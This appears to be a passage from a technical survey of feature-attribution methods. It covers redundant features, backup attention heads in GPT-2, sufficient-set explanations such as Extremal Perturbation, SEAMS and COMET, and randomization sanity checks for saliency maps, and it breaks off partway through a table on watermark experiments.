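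A ranking of one fixed model's features can be both faithful and complete. The conflict in the theorem arises only when the same ranking must also hold for other models. Correlation alone does not guarantee that training will produce opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues derive them by assuming that the two features are interchangeable in the data and that the training algorithm has no built-in preference. Under these assumptions, each order occurs half of the time.

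Two correlated features can keep a stable order if one has a clearly larger effect. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5, models stopped disagreeing about the order when the features' coefficients differed by 0.2. With a correlation of 0.99, two models still disagreed 48% of the time when the difference was 1.0. The results for a correlation of 0.9 conflict, since one table gives 48% disagreement at a difference of 0.2 and another gives none.

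Still, unstable rankings are common in practice. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found them in 68%, counting a pair of features as unstable if its order reversed at least 10% of the time. On a breast cancer dataset, a perimeter measurement and an area measurement swapped order in 48% of comparisons.

One remedy, DASH, trains many models with different seeds and averages their absolute SHAP scores, so interchangeable features get roughly equal scores. In simulations, using 25 models reduced reversals among correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the breast cancer pair, the reversal rate was still 29.8% with 25 models but fell to zero with 50.

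Scores averaged over training runs describe what training tends to produce, so they may not match the model in use. Averaging also doesn't stop redundant features from diluting each other's scores. If ten runs each give a score of 1 to a different one of ten copies of a feature and 0 to the rest, every copy averages 0.1 and ranks below a weak feature that scores 0.2 in every run.

### Backup components in language models

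A component of a language model may contribute almost nothing until a researcher disables another one. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy the name to the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts that when researchers disable (ablate) these heads, backup name movers start to copy the name, and negative name movers, which normally lower its score, lower it less.

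Suppose a name mover adds 2.0 to the score for "Mary". If ablating it makes the backups add 1.2 and the negative heads subtract 0.5 less, the score falls by only 0.3, which is 15% of the head's contribution. Ablating a backup head alone barely changes the score, because that head was adding almost nothing. Its low score is correct for the intact model but doesn't show what the head does once the name mover is gone.

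*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same pattern for whole layers when language models recall facts. Ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for backups to develop.

Part of the compensation may be a side effect of the networks' design. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites Rushing and Nanda, who traced some of it to LayerNorm, a step that rescales the combined activations, so that removing one component can enlarge the effect of the others. The paper itself argues that much of the apparent repair comes from counterweights, heads that oppose the main heads in the intact model and stop opposing them when the main heads are removed. In the name-copying circuit, all seven heads that followed the paper's predicted relationship were counterweights.

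This matters for attribution because ablating a counterweight alone should reveal it by raising the score for "Mary", whereas ablating a dormant backup alone would not reveal it. Both seem to exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one by one from the model Pythia-410M. As more heads were removed, the combined response of the backup heads grew, while the suppression from opposing heads fell almost to zero.

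### Removing features together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by ablating the main heads first and then measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining head has grown. For a feature $j$ and a set $P$ of features removed beforehand, the growth is

$$G_j(P) = \big[f(x_{-P}) - f(x_{-(P \cup \{j\})})\big] - \big[f(x) - f(x_{-j})\big],$$

where $x_{-P}$ is the input without the features in $P$. In the sheep example, removing the wool has no effect while the head is visible but lowers the output by 1 once the head is covered, so the growth is 1. For the grass it is 0.

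In GPT-2 small, the paper removed the three main name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. Earlier research had identified eight of those heads as backups. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 60% of the time with ordinary single ablation, little better than chance, and 94% of the time with conditional growth.

The method works only if the researcher removes the right features first. With ten copies of a signal, removing any eight still leaves each of the other two with a single-removal effect of zero. Only the tenth removal changes the output. A search that began with the highest single-removal score would start with the weak feature and reveal nothing about the copies.

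Testing each feature alone against the baseline is much quicker here. It takes one run per feature and gives all ten copies a score of 1. A feature that has a large effect alone but none when removed is probably redundant, while one that has a large effect only when removed probably works only in combination with another feature. But testing part of an image alone means giving the model an almost blank image, which is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may respond strangely. The test also suits attention heads poorly, because a head has little useful input when every other component is disabled.

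Removing a large group of features is also more disruptive than removing one. A drop in the output is therefore stronger evidence that the group matters if removing random groups of the same size has a smaller effect.

### Interaction scores

Interaction indices add a score for each pair of features. For the head and the wool, with the grass held constant, the simplest version is

$$I_{12} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1.$$

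The interaction value is negative when two features contribute less together than the sum of what each contributes alone, as redundant features do, and positive when they contribute more. The head and the grass have an interaction of 0 because their effects add up. Reporting the interaction of −1 between the head and the wool next to their Shapley values of 0.5 lets the reader see that they supply the same evidence.

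Pairwise scores also shrink when a feature has many copies. The Shapley interaction index averages $I$ over different sets of other features present. With ten copies, a pair interacts only when none of the other eight is present, so each of the 45 pairs gets an index of −1/9, or about −0.11. The interaction is zero on the complete input, where the other eight are present.

Positive interactions are also easy to miss. Mohseni and colleagues measured how much a pair of feature groups reveals about the prediction beyond what each group reveals alone. The strongest interactions in the EMBER-2024 dataset were positive, at about 0.20 bits, and would not have shown up in a table of correlations. They involved groups that describe how a program file is laid out and signed.

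### Scoring redundant features as a group

The most direct way to prevent dilution is to score the copies as a group. If a Shapley calculation treats all the copies as a single feature, the group gets 1 and the weak feature gets 0.2, whether there are two copies or ten. Adding the copies' individual Shapley values gives the same total here, but averaging them gives a score that shrinks as copies are added.

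The group has to include every copy of the signal. Suppose three features carry the same signal, $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, and a researcher groups only the first two. Their individual Shapley values add up to 2/3, but the pair gets 1/2 when scored as one feature. The remaining credit goes to the third feature, so even a group score can understate how much of the output the group could support alone.

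Finding groups of redundant features is harder than scoring them. Researchers often group features whose correlation exceeds a threshold, but correlated features are not always substitutes in the model, which may use only one of them. The classifier can also recognize a sheep in a photograph from either its head or its wool, though the pixels of the two regions need not be correlated. Identifying which features are substitutes in the model requires the joint removal tests described above.

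In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) require that merging two near-duplicate features leave the explanation essentially unchanged. For example, recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change its importance. Their formal test, however, deletes the duplicate's score instead of adding it to the original's. In the sheep example, deleting the wool's score would leave the head with 0.5, while recalculating without the wool would give it 1. Shapley values therefore fail the test, although the two scores together still account for the full contribution.

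### Scoring only what a feature adds

The same researchers take a different approach in *MCIR*, where Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) score each feature by what it reveals about a model's output beyond its most closely related neighbours. The measure covers a whole dataset, not a single input. Let $H_i$ be the information that the neighbours of feature $i$ carry about the output, and $U_i$ the extra information from feature $i$ once the neighbours are known. The score is

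$$C_i = \frac{2U_i}{2U_i + H_i},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. If two features are exact copies and each is the other's neighbour, both have $U_i = 0$ and score 0. A feature with any information and no neighbours scores 1, however weak it is. If the head and the wool always appeared together in the data and the grass varied independently, the scores would be 0, 0 and 1. This exaggerates the weak feature even more than removing one feature at a time does. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues leave features without neighbours out of their ranking comparisons, and acknowledge that choosing between exact copies requires group scores or outside information.

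Noisy copies are easier to handle because the original carries some information that they lack. In a simulation of household electricity use, the researchers added up to 40 noisy copies of the most important feature and measured how much the order of the four original features changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal). MCIR's ranking changed by 0.47 with 20 copies and 0.53 with 40, while a ranking by each feature's information alone changed by 1.27 and 1.33. With five copies, however, the information-only ranking did not change, while MCIR's had already changed by 0.47. The sizes of the scores changed by about the same amount under both methods.

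In another simulation, MCIR gave 98.3% of its total score to the original features and 1.3% to their proxies. Leaving out one feature at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy gave similar shares, 98.4% and 0.9%. An estimate based on Shapley values gave 66.1% to the proxies. By this measure, a method does better when it omits redundant features, which is useful for deciding which sensors a household could do without. The measure does not show whether a method identifies every feature the model uses, because a model may use a proxy constantly and MCIR will still score it near zero if another column carries the same information.

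## Explanations that look for the smallest sufficient set of features

Some methods leave out redundant features by design. They search for a small part of the input that is enough to produce the model's output, rather than scoring every feature. For the sheep photograph, that part may be the head alone, even if the classifier would recognize the animal just as well from its wool.

### What the search rewards

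An early version of the search balances the output against the size of the region it keeps. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, write it as

$$\max_m\ f(m \otimes x) - \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - \beta\, S(m).$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for pixels the method keeps and 0 for pixels it blurs, and $m \otimes x$ is the resulting image. $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the area of the mask, and $S(m)$ penalizes ragged shapes. Each kept pixel adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so keeping it improves the objective only if it raises the output by more than $\lambda$.

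Suppose a search over the earlier sheep model, $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.2x_3$, subtracts a penalty $\lambda > 0$ from the model's output for each feature it keeps. Keeping only the head scores $1 - \lambda$. Adding the wool lowers the score to $1 - 2\lambda$, because the wool duplicates the head's evidence, so the search leaves it out however small the penalty is. Adding the grass instead gives $1.2 - 2\lambda$, so the search leaves the grass out once the penalty exceeds its contribution of 0.2. If the penalty is proportional to area and the wool fills six times as much of the picture as the head, the search will keep the head rather than the wool.

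Fong and colleagues object that $\lambda$ has no clear meaning, because it trades output against area and each value gives a different mask. Their method, Extremal Perturbation, fixes the area and looks for the mask of that size with the highest output. It repeats this for six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, and selects the smallest mask whose output reaches a target, normally the class score of the whole image.

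This removes the penalty on mask size, but the mask still omits evidence. In the example, a target of 1.0 requires only the head or the wool, and a target of 1.2 requires one of them plus the grass, but no target requires both the head and the wool. The selected mask is the smallest the optimizer found that reaches the target, though another mask of the same size might do equally well. Fong and colleagues note that a distinctive part, such as a dog's nose, is usually sufficient.

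They also describe the reverse search, for a small region whose removal lowers the output. In the example, this region has to include both the head and the wool, because either one alone would keep the output high. A third version maximizes the output inside the mask minus the output outside it. Keeping only the head gives $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$, while keeping the head and the wool gives $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so this version also marks both.

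### A test with two interchangeable patches

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) created redundant features to test how attribution methods treat them. They started with an image of random noise and a network trained on ImageNet. Without changing the network, they optimized the pixels of two patches in the image until either patch alone gave the same output as both together. They moved the patches during optimization so that the result would not depend on their position.

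For each image, they added up a method's scores within each patch, then calculated the correlation between the two totals across images. A negative correlation means that a high score for one patch tends to accompany a low score for the other. In a separate test, one patch alone determined the output. They measured the relative score of the other patch, which should be close to zero.

| Method | Correlation between interchangeable patches | Relative score of an unused patch |
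|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.221 | 1.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| FullGrad | −0.130 | 1.00 |
| IBA | −0.223 | 0.211 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.571 | 0.452 |
| Extremal Perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Extremal Perturbation tends to mark only one of the two patches, as expected from its objective. It also ignores the unused patch better than the other methods do, so general inaccuracy doesn't explain why it misses the second copy. IBA, which adds noise inside the network and keeps the smallest region that preserves the predictive information, shows the same tendency.

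Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method, has the highest correlation, but it also gives the unused patch a high score. Khakzar and colleagues warn that such a method may mark both copies only because it marks everything. Grad-CAM is the only method in the table with both a positive correlation and a low score for the unused patch.

The correlation is an imperfect measure of whether a method credits both patches equally. A method that always gave the first patch ten times the score of the second could still have a correlation of 1. A mask with a limited area can also produce a negative correlation while covering part of both patches, because covering more of one leaves less area for the other. Grad-CAM++ has a strongly negative correlation without searching for a small set, so the correlation alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

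### One strawberry or the whole basket

SEAMS is a newer method of this kind, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues introduced in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (July 2026). It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(\tilde{x}) - g(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda\alpha,$$

where $g$ is the output to preserve and $\alpha$ limits the average value of the mask. The image $\tilde{x}$ keeps the original pixels inside the mask and fills the rest with blurred and distorted copies of the same photograph. The average is over random changes to this image, such as cropping and rotation.

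Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with DAVE, a method that measures sensitivity, on fourteen photographs containing several instances of one object, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors. DAVE highlighted all the visible instances, while SEAMS highlighted one or a few. They consider SEAMS's result correct because one instance is enough to preserve the prediction.

A sufficiency mask shows which pixels are enough to keep a given output, while a sensitivity map shows where changing the picture would move the output. Neither directly shows which features the model used. Trędowicz and colleagues explain DAVE's maps by saying that each instance individually influences the prediction. But if one strawberry is enough to keep the output, a gradient map could be faint on every strawberry.

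*SUNY* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2023) draws separate maps for necessity and sufficiency. It measures necessity as the fraction of the class probability lost when a region is removed, and sufficiency as the fraction that remains when only that region is kept. In a photograph of a gull, the wing was necessary and the head was sufficient. In a photograph of a dog sled, the sled was necessary and the dogs were sufficient. Taken strictly, these results conflict. If the head alone preserved the full class probability, removing the wing should not lower it, unless the removal itself disturbed the classifier. The maps are better read as showing the degree to which each region is necessary or sufficient.

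A sufficiency mask also depends on which output it has to preserve. On ten test images, SEAMS needed an average mask budget of 1.7% of the image to preserve a vision transformer's class probability, but 8.6% to approximately preserve the network's internal summary of the image. A user who wants to see more of the features the network detected could choose to preserve the internal summary, though the mask may then include features that have no bearing on the class.

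The result also depends on what fills the area outside the mask. A mask for a spaniel gave a class probability of 0.93 when the surroundings were blurred, but only 0.34 when they were plain grey. The blurred area was therefore supplying evidence that the mask did not show.

Repeating the search with different random seeds gave similar masks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for the same network and target. Masks for two different networks had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.33, which suggests that the networks rely on different evidence. But even if the search finds a similar mask every time, other masks may also be sufficient.

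### COMET and the evidence left outside the mask

COMET, the method from Zhang and colleagues that trains a model together with its pixel selector, tries to avoid leaving out the second copy. It has three parts:

- The selector looks at the whole photograph and produces a mask.
- The predictor sees only the pixels that the selector keeps, with average pixel values in place of the rest, and predicts the class.
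- The detector is a separate classifier, trained beforehand on whole photographs and then frozen. It sees only the pixels that the selector removes.

The selector and the predictor train together on the loss

$$L = L_P(\text{kept}) - a\,L_D(\text{removed}) + b\,\max(\bar{m} - t,\ 0),$$

where $L_P$ and $L_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the predictor and the detector, and $\bar{m}$ is the average value of the mask. If the selector keeps only the sheep's head, the predictor may do well, but the detector can recognize the wool in the remainder. Its loss is then low, which makes the total loss high. Keeping the wool as well brings the total down.

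The last term limits this. Zhang and colleagues use $a = 5$, $b = 100$ and $t = 0.1$, so the mask can cover up to 10% of the picture without penalty. Each further percentage point adds 1.0 to the loss, so it is worth covering only if doing so raises the detector's loss by more than 0.2. The mask is therefore unlikely to include a large but weak feature such as the grass.

Zhang and colleagues define an ideal map by two conditions. With $H$ as the uncertainty about the label $y$, they are

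$$\text{sufficiency: } H(y \mid \text{kept}) = H(y \mid x), \qquad \text{completeness: } H(y \mid \text{removed}) = H(y).$$

The kept pixels must be as informative about the label as the whole photograph, and the removed pixels must not help in guessing it. Completeness in this sense resembles coverage, but it concerns information about the label rather than what the model uses. It is unrelated to the completeness axiom. Taken literally, this kind of completeness requires the map to include the grass, which carries some information about the label. Keeping the entire photograph would satisfy both conditions, so the method needs a size penalty.

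They prove that the best selector meets both conditions if the predictor and the detector give the right probabilities for masked images. The proof leaves out the size penalty, and its assumption is doubtful for a detector trained only on whole photographs. A real detector can also be confidently wrong. With nine equally likely classes, an uninformed guess has a loss of 2.2, but giving the correct class a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. The selector could therefore gain more by making the remainder look like another animal than by removing all the evidence.

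The detector also helps with a training problem called interlocking. An untrained selector may keep mostly noise. The predictor then learns to use that noise, so keeping more of it lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this on ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The table gives the predictor's loss for each combination of what the selector keeps and what the predictor has learned from.

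| | Predictor fitted to foregrounds | Predictor fitted to backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps the foreground | 0.0027 | 0.0298 |
| Selector keeps the background | 0.0320 | 0.0080 |

When the selector and predictor both rely on the background, the loss is 0.0080. Switching only the selector to the foreground raises the loss to 0.0298, and switching only the predictor raises it to 0.0320. Training can therefore get stuck, even though switching both would lower the loss to 0.0027. The detector can help training escape because it recognizes the object in the removed foreground, which adds a penalty to the background mask.

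Zhang and colleagues assume that the backgrounds are pure noise, but a loss of 0.0080 is hard to reconcile with that. The backgrounds may carry real information, the outline of the missing object may reveal the class, or the predictor may have memorized the images.

The coverage test used an8Flower, a collection of synthetic plants in which the colour of either the flower or the stem determines the class and the rest of the plant is green. COMET scored 72.5 for overlap with the coloured part, measured over a range of cut-offs. B-cos, a network designed to be interpretable, scored 39.2, and Grad-CAM scored 15.7. A version of COMET trained on random labels scored only 5.8, so the maps depend on what the model learned. But each plant has only one informative part, so the test shows that COMET covers that part but can't show whether it would find a second feature carrying the same evidence.

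On ImageNet-9, COMET also matched the outlines of the objects better than the other methods, with a pixel precision score of 76.4 against 60.4 for B-cos and 51.2 for Grad-CAM. Setting $a$ to zero, which removes the penalty for evidence left outside the mask, lowered this score sharply. Restricting the predictor to selected pixels did not reduce accuracy, which was 94.3%, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary network of the same type.

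### What the detector recognizes and what the predictor uses

A map that covers everything the detector can recognize doesn't necessarily show what the predictor uses. The map may include both the head and the wool even if the predictor depends on the head alone, as ordinary training often encourages. The wool would then be on the map only because the detector recognizes it.

The detector can also miss evidence. If it learned to identify sheep only by their heads, it will not recognize the wool in the remainder, so the selector will not be penalized for leaving the wool out.

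COMET provides a narrower guarantee that pixels fully outside the mask cannot reach the predictor directly. They can still influence the prediction indirectly, because the selector receives the whole photograph and the shape of its mask may reveal the class.

COMET also cannot explain a classifier that is already in use, since it trains a new one. The difference objective from Fong and colleagues is more suitable for that because it applies the same classifier inside and outside the mask, so there is no separate detector that could have learned something different.

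### Finding more than one sufficient set

Another way to show redundant evidence is to keep each set small but return several. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller et al., 2018) introduced a method for this called Sufficient Input Subsets. Like the experiments that reduced CIFAR-10 images to 5% of their pixels, it masks features one by one, starting with those that matter least, but it continues until every feature is masked. It then restores features in reverse order until the output reaches a threshold, and the restored features form the first set. The method masks that set and repeats the search on the rest of the input until the remaining features can no longer bring the output to the threshold.

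If any one of several groups of features is enough for the model's prediction, the method returns each group as a separate set. If the prediction requires all the groups together, the method returns a single set containing all of them. In a beer review that a neural network rated positively for aroma, the method found three separate sets of words, each sufficient for the rating.

For the sheep model with a threshold of 1.0, the method returns the head as one set and the wool as another. Neither set includes the grass, because the remaining features only have to fall short of the threshold and may still contain weak evidence.

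Raising the threshold to 1.1 can cause the search to omit the wool. Suppose the first set is the head and the grass, which together give 1.2. The wool alone gives only 1.0, so the search stops. The wool and the grass would also have been sufficient, but the sets cannot overlap and the first one already includes the grass. Carter and colleagues impose this rule to keep the computation manageable and the sets few enough to read.

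In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) allowed some overlap. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of a classifier's confidence. For about 80% of the images, they found a set of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture.

Their widest search found an average of 1.87 sets per image when sets could not share any patches and 4.51 when two sets could share one patch. However, they also report that, without sharing, 79% of images had only one set and 15% had two, which would imply an average of about 1.2 rather than 1.87. Either way, the search found more sets when it allowed one shared patch. The true number may be higher, because a heatmap guided the search and searches of this kind don't try every combination.

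### The case for a small explanation

Anyone who can run the model can check whether a set of features is sufficient by keeping those features, masking the rest and seeing whether the output holds. The result still depends on what replaces the masked features, as the spaniel example shows, but a failure is obvious. A heatmap with thousands of different scores has no test this simple.

Small sets are also easier to read and compare. Carter and colleagues grouped the sets they found for two networks that recognize handwritten digits. One network identified a 4 from a few connected strokes, while the other used pixels spread across the whole digit. They concluded that the first network would more easily mistake other characters with similar strokes for a 4. A map that marked every informative pixel might have hidden this difference.

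Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, argue that many attribution maps include regions that add little to the prediction or even lower it. Their method, LIMA, builds a set of regions, choosing each by how much it improves the set so far, so redundant regions tend to be added late. For a misclassified image, LIMA searches for a compact region that, when shown alone, makes the model predict the correct class. This can help identify the parts of the image that misled the model.

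They also criticize the 90% rule as useful only when the classifier gives the whole photograph a high probability. If the whole photograph gets 0.30, a region that reaches 0.27 counts as sufficient, although both probabilities are low.

### Showing people several sets

Shitole and colleagues present their results as structured attention graphs. Each graph starts with up to three sufficient sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. The graph then shows smaller versions of each set, removing one more patch at each step, with the classifier's confidence for each version, so the reader can see which patches matter in which combinations.

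They tested the graphs on 60 engineering students in three groups. Each question showed two partly covered versions of a photograph and asked which one the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. Students with a graph averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10. Those with heatmaps from I-GOS, a mask-search method, averaged 5.4 and those with Grad-CAM heatmaps 5.3, little better than guessing. Students with graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while heatmap users were about equally confident either way.

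*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review from the same research group, reports that the graphs raised accuracy to 86%, from 57% without an explanation. The heatmaps lowered accuracy slightly, but not significantly. The review suggests that a single map may have misled people into focusing on one explanation.

The questions suited the graphs, which show the classifier's confidence on partly covered images. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores fell significantly when the researchers removed this highlighting, and also when they showed only the sufficient sets without the smaller versions below them. Listing several sets therefore helps less than also showing what happens when parts of them are missing. The full graphs took longer to read than heatmaps.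 They were also limited to three sets to avoid overwhelming people, so a graph can still leave out a fourth.

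## Do maps follow the model or the image? Randomization and planted-feature tests

A sheep's white wool may look important on an attribution map partly because it is bright in the photograph. Brightness, contrast and sharp edges add to a feature's salience, or how much it stands out in the input. Some attribution methods include salience in their scores, so a prominent feature can dominate the map while a dull one barely shows, whatever the model has learned.

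### Why bright areas and edges stand out

Several methods multiply a gradient by the input. The simplest, gradient × input, scores each pixel as its value times its derivative. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the pixel's brightness. If two pixels have the same derivative of 0.2 but brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, they score 0.18 and 0.02.

This multiplication can produce a recognizable picture even from meaningless gradients. If every derivative were +0.2 or −0.2 at random, each score would be a fifth of the pixel's brightness with a random sign, and a map of the absolute values would be a dim copy of the photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, multiplied images by random numbers and found that the structure of the image dominated the result, especially for mostly black images, such as handwritten digits.

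Gradients can also pick out edges without any multiplication. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and a ReLU sets each negative response to zero. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network that has one such filter and adds up its responses. In one dimension, it is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k a_{i-k}\, w_k,$$

where $w_k$ are the filter's weights and $a_j$ is 1 if the response at position $j$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The table applies an untrained filter with weights −0.5, 0.9 and −0.3 to part of a row of pixels that changes from dark to light.

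| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × brightness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.16 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In both flat areas, all the responses are positive and the gradient is 0.1. At the edge, one response is negative and drops out, which makes the gradients there four to eight times as large. Multiplying the gradient by brightness then makes the light area score four times as high as the dark one. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

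Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient calculation by setting negative values to zero at every ReLU as it works backwards through the network. Ordinary gradients combine positive and negative values, and the balance between them depends on the class. Without the negative values, the map depends more on which filters the image activated, and many of those respond to edges. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Deconvolution, seem to partly reconstruct the input. They also found that, under certain conditions, randomizing the network's weights doesn't change either method's maps.

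### Comparing a trained model with a random one

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model. The parameter test compares a trained network's map with the map from the same network after its weights are replaced with random ones. In the main version, they randomized the output layer first and worked down to the input, in 17 steps for the image network Inception-v3. In another, they randomized each layer on its own.

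In the data test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, which removed their relationship to the images, and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method gave the same map for both networks, it could not be explaining the relationship between images and labels.

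They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the scores, which shows whether pixels keep their order
- the rank correlation of the absolute scores, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the average, the contrast and the pattern of small patches
- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps.

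Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomized. In the data test, Guided Backpropagation's map changed when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but it still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0.

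The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The other three measures stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several more randomization steps. Multiplying by the input would produce this pattern, because randomizing the gradients scrambles the signs but leaves the brightness of the photograph in place. Someone looking at a map of absolute values could therefore mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

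Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no model. Its output can look like a convincing explanation because objects have edges, but neither test would change it.

### Why the tests can mislead

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested whether the multiplication was responsible by running Integrated Gradients on Inception with and without the multiplier $x_i - x'_i$. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half as high. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, both versions responded to randomization. Each token enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the scores over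 this list, so much of the multiplier's effect probably cancelled out.

One recommended check is to compare maps with and without the multiplier, which takes almost no extra computation. The version without it shows average sensitivity along the path rather than each feature's contribution, so its scores no longer add up to the change in output. A large difference between the two maps is still a warning that brightness may be affecting the attributions.

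The outcome also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks, and their similarity couldn't be used to judge the method.

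They designed tasks in which a trained network's map ought to differ from a random network's. In one, a network had to recognize whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, the image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to identify the digit while another learned to identify the added shape. In a third, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation's maps for the trained networks differed clearly from those for random networks, and in the last two tasks the trained networks' maps highlighted the object that determined the label.

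This shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But Adebayo and colleagues found hardly any response on ordinary photographs, so this result doesn't make the method safe to use on them. Yona and Greenfeld also rely on example maps and report no similarity scores. They accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but conclude that this requirement may be too weak to show which method is better.

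Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found that pure noise does extremely well on the parameter test. One factor in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated maps of random numbers have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor, and so the similarity, almost zero. The test treats low similarity as success. Gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise, so this may be part of the reason plain gradients pass so easily.

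Binder and colleagues also object that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a lake or a lawn, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give it no attribution before or after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential after the layers above them are randomized. A theorem in the paper compares two groups with the same number of activations, where those in one group are five times as large. If the larger activations have a positive total after random weighting, the smaller ones have at most about a 6% chance of contributing more.

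Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of the network VGG-16, randomized the rest, and computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of one layer after another until it reaches the pixels. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish were still visible in the maps. In ResNet-34, where some connections skip over layers, randomizing one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map would hardly change either. They conclude that researchers should use the randomization test only to establish whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

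Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two fixes. The first averages the maps of several slightly altered inputs before making comparisons, which removes some of the noise. The second, as described in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), replaces pixel-by-pixel comparison with a check of how far a map's entropy, a measure of its complexity, rises once the whole network is random.

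The entropy version may favour sparse maps. A map with one bright patch on a blank background has low entropy, which can rise a lot. A map with graded scores for many features starts with higher entropy, which may rise less even if the map describes the trained network better.

Randomization tests do not measure coverage. A method that gave a score of 1 to the region with the largest gradient and 0 to everything else would pass, because its maps would change with the model, but it would omit all the other features the model uses. A method that fails may still omit very little. For example, in Khakzar and colleagues' test with two interchangeable patches, Guided Backpropagation tended to mark both, although it also marked an unused patch.

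### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked how much attribution scores depend on salience and how much on what a model has learned. They started from a well-known case in which Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to discover that a classifier recognized horses partly by a photographer's watermark. The map highlighted the watermark, which did appear mainly on horse pictures, but it might have done so even if the watermark had been useless for recognizing horses.

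Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark near the top, so the watermark was informative about the class. In the second, half of each class had it, so it was uninformative. In the third, no photograph had it. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five data splits and five random initializations.

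The networks learned different things. The table gives each network's AUROC, the percentage chance that the network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
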